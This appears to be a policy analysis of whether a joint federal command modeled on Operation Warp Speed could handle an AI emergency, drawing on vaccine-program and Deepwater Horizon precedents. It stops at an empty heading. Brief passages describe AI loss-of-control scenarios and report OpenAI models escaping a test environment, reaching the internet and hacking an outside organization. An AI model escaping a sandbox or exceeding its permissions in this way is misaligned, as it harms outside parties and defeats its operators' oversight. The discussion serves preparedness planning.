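# Could a Joint Command Modeled on Operation Warp Speed Run an AI Emergency Response?

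## AI emergencies and the federal bodies that would face one

An AI emergency is a time-sensitive threat that arises from an AI system or its misuse and is serious enough to need a national response. No single U.S. agency is in charge of that response. Legal powers, money and technical knowledge are spread across departments, and much of the knowledge is outside government. In 2020 the federal government brought scattered capacities together through Operation Warp Speed, in which the health and defense departments worked jointly to get COVID-19 vaccines developed, made and delivered. Operation Warp Speed was a joint command, a temporary body in which two or more agencies share one leadership, budget and goal. The question is whether a joint command could also run the federal response to an AI emergency.

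A run of technology failures in November 2026 made the question more pressing. Within days, Microsoft email stopped working, flights halted nationwide, JPMorgan Chase's banking services went down, and outages hit Apple, Marriott and an internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA), according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, ruled out an attack and said that companies and institutions were patching old systems. The Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, blamed "the SI", short for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI, according to Lichtenberg's *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio saw no sign that the incidents were related, according to Townhall's *Fox News' Laura Ingraham Couldn't Believe We Have No Cybersecurity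 Czar* (2026). The week may not even have been unusual. Rob Karas, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said in MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) that outages were up only "a little bit" on the previous year, though his count probably stopped before the failures at JPMorgan Chase and Apple. Several officials had given conflicting explanations, and it was unclear which was the government's.

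### Three kinds of emergency

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Training requires compute, meaning specialized chips and the data centers that house them. It produces model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, often for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

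Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, applied to AI the planning methods that governments use for terrorism and pandemics. Their scenarios match the three kinds of emergency that people in the field usually discuss. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers similar emergencies: autonomous cyber weapons, wider access to biological weapons, and AI systems that malfunction and cause massive damage.

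Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside its operators' control and they cannot readily restore it. Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer hands more and more of its own research to an AI system until the staff can no longer follow or check the work. A much smaller event of this type has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet without permission and hacked into an outside organization. CNAS called it the first publicly known incident of its type.

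In a misuse emergency, people use an AI system to carry out a cyber attack or make weapons. Wasil and colleagues imagine a company that publishes the weights of a model with safeguards against helping people build biological weapons. Within a few months someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards, and by then copies of the model are on computers around the world.

The remaining kind of emergency is theft of model weights. For example, a foreign state might use a company insider to copy a powerful model that its developer had withheld as unsafe. If the state then runs the model without safeguards, the theft can lead to a loss of control in another country.

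These differences determine how much an emergency command could still do. If the dangerous model is still inside one company, the government can act there. Wasil and colleagues would have it halt further development, secure the weights and convene experts within 48 hours. Once the weights are outside the company, nobody can recall them, so a command that starts work after a theft would have few options. For the theft and weapons scenarios, Wasil and colleagues therefore focus almost entirely on prevention.

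The November outages do not fit neatly into any of the three. If Clayton's explanation is right, AI tools had found many old software flaws and defenders caused the outages by rushing to fix them, with no attacker or runaway system involved. An AI emergency body might still have to handle such a problem, which calls for different skills from shutting down a model.

### What each agency can do

The Commerce Department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government and was known until 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI has technical evaluators but no general power to make a company hand over a model. CNAS noted in 2025 that developers shared information under voluntary commitments that already faced hurdles, and it urged the government to fund CAISI properly and make it the lead agency for AI risks. Commerce also has an export-control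 bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which can refuse licenses for sales of advanced chips abroad and penalize companies that ship without one. These legal powers cover exports and transfers overseas, so they give the bureau little control over a model running in an American data center. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, says no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

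The Energy Department's national laboratories have supercomputers, secure sites and scientists with firsthand knowledge of nuclear weapons. Since November 2025 the department has also run the Genesis Mission, a program to build a shared AI platform for science from the laboratories' computers and federal datasets, CIO Dive reported. The department could give an emergency command a secure place to examine a dangerous model. But it controls the laboratories' computers because the government owns them, which gives it no authority over a private developer's data center.

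The Defense Department has by far the most money of these bodies. One of its software agreements, with Dell, was worth $9.7 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*. Within the department, the NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, and Cyber Command carries out military operations in cyberspace. Both have skilled hackers who would help against a foreign thief or attacker. But their legal powers mainly concern foreign threats, and federal law restricts using the military for law enforcement in the United States, where most frontier developers are.

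CISA, in the Department of Homeland Security, is the civilian cyber defense agency. It can order civilian federal agencies to patch their systems, but banks, airlines and AI companies are mostly free to ignore its advice. It is short of people and money. In the spring of 2026 the administration proposed cutting its programs by $700 million, and the agency has lost over 1,000 employees since January 2025, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). By November 2026 it had gone 22 months without a confirmed director. After the outages the White House lifted the limits on CISA's hiring, with a plan to hire 200 "mission-critical" staff and then at least 400 more, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026). New staff will help, but they will not quickly replace the lost experience.

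The FBI has the most direct powers over people and property inside the country. Its agents can search premises and seize equipment with a court's approval. Its director, Kash Patel, said in November 2026 that one operation against online fraud had seized nearly $17 billion and more than 14,000 devices. These powers depend on a suspected crime, so they are much better suited to the theft of model weights than to an AI system misbehaving inside its developer's own network.

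The White House can direct all of these agencies, but its own offices mainly advise and coordinate. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021 to be the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that President Trump removed the office's head, Sean Cairncross, in November 2026. Cairncross had helped lead the response to Mythos, an Anthropic model able to carry out cyber attacks, according to the same story. Reports conflicted over who replaced him. MeriTalk named Davies as acting director, while Townhall reported that Clayton was filling in until the Senate confirmed Davies. Clayton also leads the Super Intelligence Force, the federal AI task force that Trump announced in October 2026.

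The president has legal tools that the agencies lack. The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets him put government orders ahead of private ones and demand information from industry. President Biden's 2023 order used it to make developers report on their most powerful models, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Trump's June 2026 order aimed to give the government more insight into models before release. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a machine-written summary in an online archive of AI laws, lists among the order's measures a clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity and classified benchmarks for AI models. Companies still seem to have no general duty to report incidents to the federal government. The new task force's charter reportedly proposes to examine whether AI laboratories should have to report breaches and hacking incidents, according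 to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

So the agency with the money has limited authority at home, the one that tests models cannot compel anyone, and the one that can seize computers may do so only in connection with a crime. These gaps are the best argument for pairing agencies. The argument is weaker on expertise in advanced AI, which CNAS found remains concentrated in a handful of companies. Pairing two departments that lack this expertise would not supply it, so a joint command would have to draw on the same companies whose systems had caused the emergency.

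### The existing plan for cyber incidents

The federal government has a plan for large cyber incidents, the 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which is based on a presidential directive from the same year. CISA published a draft revision, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), and took public comments until February 2025, but the revision was still a draft in late November 2026.

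The plan assigns the lead by task. The FBI leads in investigating and countering whoever is behind an incident, CISA gives technical help to the affected organizations, and intelligence officials collect and analyze information about the threat. Matthews explained in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* that a Cyber Unified Coordination Group brings them together during a major incident. The affected organization runs its own response alongside them. The draft's severity scale runs from level zero ("white") to level five ("black"), which means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of government or American lives.

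This is coordination rather than a joint command, since each agency keeps its own leadership and budget. It is also voluntary for everyone outside the federal government, as Dark Reading's *CISA Releases Draft of National Cyber Incident Response Plan* pointed out. The arrangement could work reasonably well for an AI-enabled attack on a power company, because the FBI would have an attacker to pursue and CISA would have a victim to help. In a loss of control, the same company may be both the victim and the source of the threat, and there may be no human attacker. The plan is also limited to network events that involve security weaknesses, so it would not cover a model found in testing to be able to design a biological weapon. The Future Society says that no federal plan governs what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

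Wasil and colleagues note that a government employee who receives a worrying report about a model may not know whom to tell, and a senior official who hears of it may not understand the danger. A joint command would not solve this by itself, because somebody has to recognize the emergency before anyone can activate the command.

### Two meanings of a Warp Speed for AI

When people call for an "Operation Warp Speed for AI", they usually want faster AI development. In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, a July 2025 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, the economist Sebastien Laye proposed that the government set definitions and benchmarks, fund ambitious research, coordinate compute and protect the laboratories from spies. The goal was an AI system that could compress ten years of machine learning progress into one, and Laye was certain that this would take only a year with the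 right coordination. The emphasis on speed is also common outside AI. *The COVID Emergency is Almost Over* (Robertson, 2023) treated the vaccine program as a lesson in rapid research and development.

The other possible meaning is a command that responds when an AI system has caused a crisis or is about to. The two could easily conflict, since a program for faster development would depend on training and running models, while an emergency command might have to stop both. No one appears to have argued in print for an emergency command modeled on Warp Speed. The nearest proposals follow other precedents. Wasil and colleagues suggested an AI emergency preparedness office similar to the White House's pandemic office, which plans and coordinates. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes a crash program of research and coordination ahead of any disaster,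 which would bring the heads of the top AI companies together under a government project and build government-owned data centers. The case for the emergency version therefore has to come from how comparable efforts have worked.

Four questions are useful for judging each of them:

1. **Who pairs?** One partner should bring something that the other lacks, and someone must be able to settle disputes between them. For AI the possible partners include Commerce, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, and the right pair may depend on the kind of emergency.
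2. **What is delivered?** A deliverable is the concrete result that a joint command exists to produce. Vaccine doses are one example and software patches are another. Stopping a single AI system is harder to describe in these terms, and so is keeping stolen weights from spreading.
3. **Do the companies comply?** The government can pay a company to make something that the company already wants to sell. It may need legal force to make a frontier developer switch off a profitable model or open its systems to inspectors.
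4. **Does one number measure success?** Officials can count doses delivered. They can also count patched systems, although a high count would be a poor sign of success if the patches themselves caused outages. For a loss of control it is not obvious what they would count, particularly if they cannot tell whether another copy of the system is still running.

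## Operation Warp Speed, 2020–2021

Each of these questions had a fairly clear answer in Operation Warp Speed, which helps explain why people keep proposing to copy it. The federal government announced the program on May 15, 2020. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether Americans may use a vaccine, authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine 210 days later, on December 11. That was considerably faster than for any previous vaccine, according to *Accelerated COVID-19 Vaccine Development Status and Efforts to Address Manufacturing Challenges* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

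The companies had a head start. Research on a vaccine began in January 2020, and the health department had signed agreements with three companies before the program existed, according to GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021).

### What each department brought

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) supplied the scientific judgment. Staff at its National Institutes of Health helped companies find clinical trial sites and volunteers. Its Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority could fund vaccines and had experience judging which were ready. The FDA is also part of HHS.

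The Defense Department supplied planners, logistics and, above all, contracting staff, who negotiated with the companies on behalf of HHS. They often used "other transaction agreements", a flexible type of contract exempt from some federal purchasing rules. About $8.8 billion of the first $13 billion went through these agreements. The department also took protective equipment to trial sites, and Army engineers oversaw construction at vaccine plants.

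Moncef Slaoui, a former pharmaceutical executive, led the scientific side as chief adviser, and Army General Gustave Perna ran operations. Both answered to the secretaries of the two departments, who co-chaired the program.

GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022) reports that officials from both departments said the program had needed both sets of skills. The way the partnership ended supports their claim, although they had an obvious reason to praise their own work together. When it dissolved on December 31, 2021, HHS still lacked staff for security, supply and distribution, and the Defense Department had agreed to keep helping HHS buy vaccines until at least September 2023. The Defense Department had assigned only 76 officials to the program as of September 2021, so a partner may not need to send many people if they can do things that the other department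 cannot.

Some confusion between agencies remained under joint leadership. Two vaccine companies told GAO that they sometimes had to report the same information several times to different officials, and that it was unclear who in the government made the decisions. This improved over time, but a new command would have much less time to resolve such confusion in an AI emergency that unfolds in days.

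### Spending money to save time

The program started with a target of delivering 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine by January 2021, which HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (2020) set in June 2020. The Department of Defense's *Operation Warp Speed Timeline* (2021) also lists tests and treatments as part of the mission, and records the purchase of 1.25 million courses of an antibody drug. But the target covered only vaccine doses, so everyone involved knew what the main deliverable was.

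Nobody knew which vaccine would work, so the program backed several at once. It looked for candidates with good early data that could start large trials between July and November 2020, and for companies that could make more than 100 million doses by the middle of 2021. It chose six candidates, two from each of three technologies:

- Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry genetic instructions that make human cells produce the virus's spike protein, which trains the immune system.
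- Viral vector vaccines deliver similar instructions inside a harmless virus.
- Protein vaccines contain the spike protein itself.

Of the three vaccine technologies the program funded, only protein vaccines had a record of licensed products. The program's officials hoped that the two newer technologies would be faster. Funding all three meant that a flaw in one would not cause the whole program to fail.

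| Company | Technology | First production order (100 million doses) | First US authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, with BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion | December 18, 2020 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | $1 billion | February 27, 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | None by January 2022 |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | None by January 2022 |
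| Sanofi, with GSK | Protein | $1.8 billion | None by January 2022 |

The companies then overlapped steps they would normally do in sequence. A vaccine usually goes through three phases of human trials, each larger and more expensive than the last, and the company can stop early if the results are bad. Under the program, every company that reached the third phase started it before finishing the first. One company told GAO that it reviewed its data and started moving to the third phase in three weeks, instead of the six months it might normally have taken. All six companies still took the basic safety step of testing their vaccines on small groups before giving them to large ones.

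Manufacturing also started before the trial results were in. If a vaccine failed, its doses would be worthless, and few companies would take that risk alone on hundreds of millions of doses, so the government took on much of it. Between March and November 2020, it made awards with an estimated value of $12.8 billion to develop vaccines and make or buy an initial 600 million doses. Five of the six companies could collect payments as they met production milestones, whether or not the FDA had authorized their vaccines. With doses already made, the program could start shipping them as soon as the FDA authorized them, and the first Americans got their shots on December 14.

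Some companies also got separate money for research and trials. The Congressional Research Service (2020) listed $456 million in development money for Johnson & Johnson on top of its $1 billion order, and $38 million for a Merck candidate still in its first phase of trials. By mid-March 2021 the government had committed at least $20 billion. Rappler put the total at more than $30 billion in January 2022.

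Some of this money went to vaccines that Americans did not get. The first orders from AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi were worth $4.6 billion together, and none of the three had a US authorization by January 2022. The government could cancel the contracts, so it may not have paid the full amount. Even if it did, the total was small next to the cost of the pandemic, and officials had accepted from the start that some of the vaccines they funded would fail.

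An AI command could copy this approach when several attempts can run at the same time and a failed one costs only money. For example, it could pay several teams to write fixes for the same software flaw and use the best fix. The approach would work less well against a human attacker, who could learn from a failed attempt and change tactics.

### Why the companies cooperated

The companies already wanted to sell a COVID-19 vaccine, since the first to succeed would have customers all over the world. The program only had to make it less risky for them to move faster, and did not have to persuade them to change direction.

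Moderna's contracts show how generous the government's terms could be. In April 2020, HHS gave the company $430 million for trials and other development work. In August, the Defense Department ordered 100 million doses at $12.25 each and promised another $3 a dose if the FDA authorized the vaccine by January 31, 2021, which it did. The contract also gave the government options on up to 400 million more doses at $16.50. Moderna kept the rights to the technology it had developed earlier.

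In return, Moderna and the four other companies that took development money let government officials into their factories, where the officials could see production problems early. At two manufacturing sites, 16 people from the Defense Department worked as quality control staff until the operators could hire their own.

The program used legal force mostly to help the vaccine companies. By December 2020, officials had used the Defense Production Act to put 18 supply contracts for these companies ahead of other orders. Compelling an unwilling AI developer would be a very different use of the law. Janssen warned, however, that the priority orders could cause shortages of other lifesaving medicines, and officials acknowledged that the orders were starting to crowd out other products, including the seasonal flu vaccine.

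### How Pfizer stayed outside

Pfizer took a purchase contract but no development money. In July 2020, the government agreed to buy 100 million doses at $19.50 each, or $1.95 billion in total. It would pay only after the FDA authorized or licensed the vaccine, and only as Pfizer delivered the doses.

Because Pfizer paid for its own research, it could refuse conditions that the others accepted. No government officials worked in its plants, and program officials knew less about its production than about any other company's. The Defense Department's contracts with the other five companies also required each to license its technology if it stopped making its vaccine or went bankrupt, so that another manufacturer could supply the government. Pfizer's agreement did not include this clause.

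Pfizer was the first company to get an authorization, and in March 2021 it supplied about 11 million of the 21 million doses distributed each week, more than Moderna and Janssen combined. In December 2020 the government had ordered another 100 million doses from it, with options for 400 million more, according to the Department of Defense. The program helped Pfizer by guaranteeing it a buyer and giving its contract priority for supplies, as it did for the other companies. But Pfizer would probably have developed the vaccine anyway, so the program should get only part of the credit for Pfizer's output.

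The government could tolerate this because both sides wanted a working vaccine. Pfizer would earn nothing until it delivered one, so officials had little need to supervise it. A well-funded frontier developer could just as easily turn down federal funding and any inspections that came with it. That refusal would matter much more if the government wanted a model switched off. The government could offer to cover the lost revenue, but that may not be enough for a company that fears falling behind its competitors.

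The licensing clause also had a practical weakness. Defense officials told GAO that anyone who took over production would need the right expertise and facilities, and that buying extra doses from another company might make more sense. Likewise, the legal right to take over an AI system would be of little use to a command that had no one who knew how to run it.

### Why doses were a good goal

Vaccine doses made a good goal because officials could count them, somebody independent checked them, progress lasted, and partial success was still worth a lot. Any joint command would benefit from a goal with the same properties.

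Doses were easy to count, but officials had to decide whether to count them when they were released, distributed or given to patients. By late March 2021, manufacturers had released 226 million doses, the government had distributed about 181 million, and health workers had reported giving about 148 million. Only the last figure measures vaccinations, and the program had the least control over it. The program's headline target was for doses delivered, so it could have met that target in full while millions of doses sat unused in freezers.

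The FDA served as the program's independent check. Manufacturers could make doses before the FDA authorized a vaccine, but they could not release them to the government until it did. For the first two vaccines, the FDA had trial data showing about 95% efficacy, with a typical follow-up of two months after the second dose. In April 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also recommended pausing use of Janssen's vaccine after six cases of a rare and severe type of blood clot.

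The FDA belongs to one of the two departments that ran the program, so it was not entirely an outsider. But the FDA, rather than the people trying to hit the target, decided whether a vaccine was good enough, and that separation was what mattered. CAISI could perhaps do the same job for an AI command, provided its testers did not answer to whoever was running the response.

Progress was also hard to undo. People who had been vaccinated stayed vaccinated, so every week of work added to the total. Protection faded and new variants appeared, so by January 2022 the government was managing booster doses as well, but this happened over months, which gave the program time to respond. Progress in cyber defense can disappear much faster, because an attacker who finds that a company has fixed one flaw can start looking for another the same day.

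The last property may be the hardest to reproduce. A vaccine program that delivers half its doses on time still protects millions of people, and one that backs six vaccines can succeed with three. Some AI emergencies are similar, since each hospital or bank that fixes its software is safer whatever the others do. A loss of control might be very different, because if an AI system can copy itself, shutting down nine out of ten copies could achieve almost nothing.

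### Missed targets

The program missed its original target of 300 million doses for January 2021. On January 12, HHS Secretary Alex Azar said that nearly 38 million doses were available for states to order, according to Rev's *Operation Warp Speed COVID-19 Press Conference Transcript by Defense Officials January 12* (2021). By January 31, companies had released 63.7 million doses to the government, about a fifth of the target and 32% of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna were due to supply by the end of March.

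By December 2020, the target had become easier to meet. The web version of HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* still gave a goal of 300 million doses, but only the "initial doses" had to be available by January 2021. The first target was probably never realistic. The program had looked for companies that could make more than 100 million doses by the middle of 2021, and three of them would have had to do so about six months early. An ambitious target may have helped create urgency, but if a command can change its own goal, someone outside it needs to keep track of the original.

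Production later caught up. Companies released an average of 8 million doses a week until mid-February 2021 and 24 million a week from late February to late March. At the later rate, they would have reached 300 million in the second half of April, nearly three months late. By September 2021, the government had acquired over 673 million doses, enough to fully vaccinate 373 million people, more than the US population.

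GAO found that the early effort to get doses to patients fell short of the expectations officials had set. Federal planners had worked mainly with the states, so some local health departments and health care providers did not know how many doses they would get or when. Allocations fell unexpectedly in the second week. In January, Azar recommended opening vaccination to more people before more doses were available.

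This part of the work depended on thousands of clinics and pharmacies that the command did not run. A program to distribute software patches would have the same difficulty, because people outside the command would have to install them.

### Earlier research

A common objection is that the program gets credit for science others had done years before, and GAO's evidence supports much of this. All six companies told GAO that earlier experience with their vaccine technology had helped them through key steps. One had already run more than ten animal safety studies on the same technology and saw no need for separate ones on its COVID-19 vaccine. Janssen had used its viral vector in an Ebola vaccine. The Defense Department's research agency had awarded Moderna a grant of up to $24.6 million for mRNA research in October 2013.

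The program was still needed to pay for factories and move hundreds of millions of doses around the country. But it sped up the last stages of a process that was already well advanced, so we should be careful about expecting the same speed from a field that is starting with less groundwork.

Robertson turned this into a condition for copying the model. The challenge should be obviously important and urgent, the fundamental research should already exist, and the technology should have reached at least level 5 on the government's nine-level readiness scale. On the HHS version of the scale, a vaccine reaches level 5 roughly when it has shown promise in animals and its developers are working out how to manufacture it. Software patching is far beyond the equivalent stage, but it is much less clear that methods for regaining control of an escaped AI system have reached it.

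## The Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010

When BP's Macondo well blew out on April 20, 2010, the company had no quick, tested way to stop oil escaping 5,000 feet underwater. The explosion killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling the well in the Gulf of Mexico, and the rig sank two days later. Oil flowed from the wreckage for 87 days. The only remedy experts trusted was a relief well, a second well drilled to meet the first underground so that crews can plug it. BP expected the relief well to take about 100 days.

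The spill is the closest precedent for an AI system failing inside its developer's own network, because BP alone had the equipment to reach the well and held most of the knowledge needed to close it. The fullest account is *Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, an independent body that President Obama set up in May 2010. The paper relies partly on confidential interviews, so outsiders cannot check all of it.

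### BP's duty to act

Congress had settled who was responsible long before the spill. The Clean Water Act of 1972 required the president to publish a national plan for oil spills, and Congress ordered a stronger version in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez tanker disaster. The commission's staff set out the arrangement in the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*:

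1. The company that leases the drilling area is the "responsible party". It must start cleaning up immediately, and it pays for the cleanup and the damage.
2. A Federal On-Scene Coordinator, who is a Coast Guard officer when the spill is in coastal waters, supervises the company. If the spill is a substantial threat to public health or welfare, the coordinator must direct the whole response.
3. The coordinator, state officials and the company work together in a unified command. If they disagree, the coordinator decides.
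4. For a "spill of national significance", the Coast Guard can appoint a National Incident Commander to coordinate resources nationally and deal with the public.

At the end of April 2010, the Coast Guard chose its commandant, Admiral Thad Allen, for a job it had never filled before. The rules gave little detail about the job. Allen saw it mainly as handling politics and strategy so that others could run operations, but by July he was personally approving BP's main steps.

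Unlike the companies in Operation Warp Speed, BP was part of the command. Its employees worked next to Coast Guard officers, and some Coast Guard members reported to a BP employee. This was practical, since BP knew its own equipment and would have to pay for the work anyway, but it looked terrible to the public. When a Coast Guard admiral called BP "our partner" at a press conference, Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano immediately contradicted her. In his after-action report, on the National Response Team's website, Allen nevertheless called the national plan a sound framework that had allowed enough freedom to adapt.

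The law also gave BP mixed incentives. It faced a civil penalty of up to $1,000 for each barrel spilled, or $3,000 if it had been grossly negligent, so it wanted to stop the leak as much as anyone did but had little interest in an accurate measurement. At $1,000 a barrel, the penalty would have been about $435 million for 87 days at an early official estimate of 5,000 barrels a day, and $4.9 billion for the government's final total of 4.9 million barrels.

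### Who could reach the well

BP controlled the remotely operated vehicles at the wellhead and all the ship traffic above it. It also had plenty of money. Like Operation Warp Speed, it worked on several solutions at once, and each team could buy whatever it needed. One contractor recalled that BP bought machine shops that would not put its orders first.

The government's expertise came from the Minerals Management Service, the Interior Department's offshore drilling regulator, which had at most five people in Houston to follow BP's work. One of them worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half of the engineering meetings he was supposed to attend. BP wrote each procedure, officials in Houston and then Louisiana reviewed it, and the Coast Guard coordinator gave final approval. The reviewers checked whether a procedure was safe and followed the rules, but did not try to judge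 whether it would work.

Taking over the closing of the well from BP was not a serious option for the government. When senior Interior officials asked two of the regulator's employees what they would do if the government took charge, both said they would hire one of the major oil companies.

### How much oil was leaking

*The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, shows that the official estimate of the flow rose more than 50-fold during the response. The August figures are from MIT Sloan (2024).

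| Date in 2010 | Official estimate (barrels a day) | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| April 24 | Up to 1,000 | Apparently a BP figure with no supporting documents |
| April 28 | 5,000 | One government scientist's rough visual estimate |
| May 27 | 12,000–25,000 | Minimum estimates from video, aerial images and collected oil |
| June 10 | 20,000–40,000 | Pooled estimates from six experts |
| June 15 | 35,000–60,000 | Video, acoustic and pressure data, and collected oil |
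| August 2 | 53,000–62,000 | Pressure readings after the well was closed |

The 5,000 figure came from a one-page email, which its author sent mainly to warn officials that 1,000 was much too low. He called his estimate very rough, and it left out one of the two leaks, but it remained the official estimate for a month.

Better estimates were available. On May 12, BP released 30 seconds of video of the main leak, and within a day at least three outside scientists had calculated much higher rates. One of them, Steven Wereley of Purdue University, used software to track shapes in the plume and told Congress a week later that about 50,000 barrels a day were escaping. BP said that nobody could estimate the flow accurately, but it had already told members of Congress in private that the maximum was 60,000 barrels a day, with a middle estimate of 40,000.

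Officials insisted that they had planned the surface cleanup for the worst case, and the commission's staff found no clear evidence that the low estimates of the flow had harmed it. The estimates did more harm to the work at the well. In early May, BP lowered a 98-ton steel dome over the main leak and predicted that it would capture about 85% of the oil. The ship connected to it could process only 15,000 barrels a day, about a quarter of the real flow. The dome failed before this mattered, because gas and cold seawater formed an icy slush that blocked it. Officials later said the high flow had made the slush form faster. BP made the same mistake in June, when it expected equipment with a capacity of 25,000 barrels a day to catch most of the oil.

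### The top kill, May 2010

On May 10, Obama told Energy Secretary Steven Chu, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, to form a scientific team. Chu called several prominent scientists the next day and asked them to be in Houston the following morning. They included Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb. Peter Flemings, a geoscientist at the University of Texas, was on a hiking holiday when Chu's assistant asked him to join a web conference that would start in a few hours, according to UT Jackson School of Geosciences' *Uncharted Waters* (2013).

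Engineers from three of the Energy Department's national laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, were already helping BP examine the well. The national spill plan gave the department no role, so at first its scientists could only advise. They also had to learn petroleum engineering as they went. The laboratory staff worked on the eighteenth floor of BP's headquarters and the regulators on the third. One regulator who was there for more than two months never dealt with the laboratory staff.

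BP's first big attempt to stop the flow was a "top kill", pumping heavy drilling mud into the well fast enough to force the oil back down. Paul Tooms, BP's head of engineering, later recalled that it was unlikely to work if more than 15,000 barrels a day were flowing. The laboratories' engineers had modeled it using the official figure of 5,000. On the day it began, a BP engineer told a senior official that the limit was about 13,000. The official replied that a new government estimate would put the minimum flow at 12,000 to 25,000, but they still went ahead with the attempt.

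BP made three attempts between May 26 and May 28, pumping up to 80 barrels of mud a minute. It also pumped in pieces of tire rubber and golf balls to clog the leak, although a BP employee had assured Chu's team the day before the operation that this was no longer an option. None of it worked. Chu could apparently have stopped the operation himself, but the Department of Energy's *May 28, 2010* (2010) described the attempt as BP's decision, with Chu's team giving advice and technical support.

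Accounts differ on how the top kill ended. A writer at Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog about the offshore industry, argues that Chu stopped it over the objections of BP's engineers and that it would probably have succeeded on May 28, which was 48 days before the oil stopped. The writer draws on an engineering study, *Analysis of Well Containment and Control Attempts* (Tyagi, Smith and Bourgoyne, 2011). But BP executives and Chu's advisers both told the commission's staff that the two sides had agreed to stop. Their account is more convincing, because the executives would have had good reason to blame the government if it had overruled them. It is still unclear whether more pumping would have worked.

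That night, BP's teams met privately to work out what had gone wrong. A senior regulator and a Coast Guard admiral surprised BP staff by walking into one of the meetings and saying they had a right to be there. After this, the government supervised BP much more closely. BP had to present its plans to Chu's scientists, who did their own analysis and made BP prepare for the worst case. On June 19, the Coast Guard put this in writing, telling BP to submit every containment decision for review before acting. Chu's team could now effectively veto BP's plans, even though it still had no formal place in the command.

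BP's explanation for the top kill's failure may have delayed capping the well by weeks. BP thought that pressure-relief disks in the well's casing had given way and let the mud escape sideways into the rock. If so, sealing the top of the well could send oil out the same way and up through the sea floor, where containing it would be nearly impossible. BP had been considering a cap as its next step, but it and the government put that aside and concentrated on collecting oil. Several government scientists later decided that the flow had probably just been too strong for the mud. The low estimates of the flow may therefore have delayed the cap, which eventually worked. The length of any delay is hard to judge, because *Scientific basis for safely shutting in the Macondo Well* (Hickman, Hsieh and colleagues, 2012) describes a cap as having been a leading option as soon as the top kill failed.

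### The well integrity test, July 2010

By July 12, BP had bolted a capping stack, a tight-fitting set of valves, to the top of the well. Closing the valves would show whether the well was sound, since an underground leak would keep the pressure low. Hickman and colleagues, who were part of a government team studying that risk, explain that BP and the government agreed in advance how to respond to each result:

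- **Below 6,000 pounds per square inch (psi):** the well was probably leaking badly, and BP would have to reopen it within six hours.
- **Between 6,000 and 7,500 psi:** the result was unclear, and the well could stay closed for 24 hours.
- **Above 7,500 psi:** the well was probably sound, and the test could go on for at least 48 hours.

About two hours before the test was due to start, experts from Exxon and Shell pointed out risks that neither BP nor the government had considered. Allen postponed it for a day while the scientists consulted more experts, who thought the risks were manageable. After another day's delay to repair a small leak in the stack, BP closed the valves on July 15.

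The pressure rose to about 6,600 psi, in the unclear range. One model suggested that 3,500 barrels a day were leaking into the rock, and Chu's advisers concluded within 90 minutes that BP should reopen the well. BP disagreed. Admiral Kevin Cook, Allen's representative in Houston, then reminded the officials in charge that both sides had agreed to keep the well closed for 24 hours if the pressure fell in this range, and they let it stay closed overnight.

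Paul Hsieh of the US Geological Survey spent the night in California modeling the oil reservoir, using a phone photograph of the pressure readings a colleague had sent. His software was designed for groundwater. He assumed that 55,000 barrels a day had been escaping, and could reproduce the readings without assuming a leak, because the reservoir had lost so much oil. With the old estimate of 5,000 barrels a day, he would probably have found too little depletion to explain the low pressure.

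Hsieh and BP presented their analyses the next morning, and the officials kept the well closed, reviewing the decision every six hours. Ships surveyed the sea floor for leaks and found none. BP pumped cement into the well in early August and completed the seal through the relief well on September 19.

### Did the outside scientists help?

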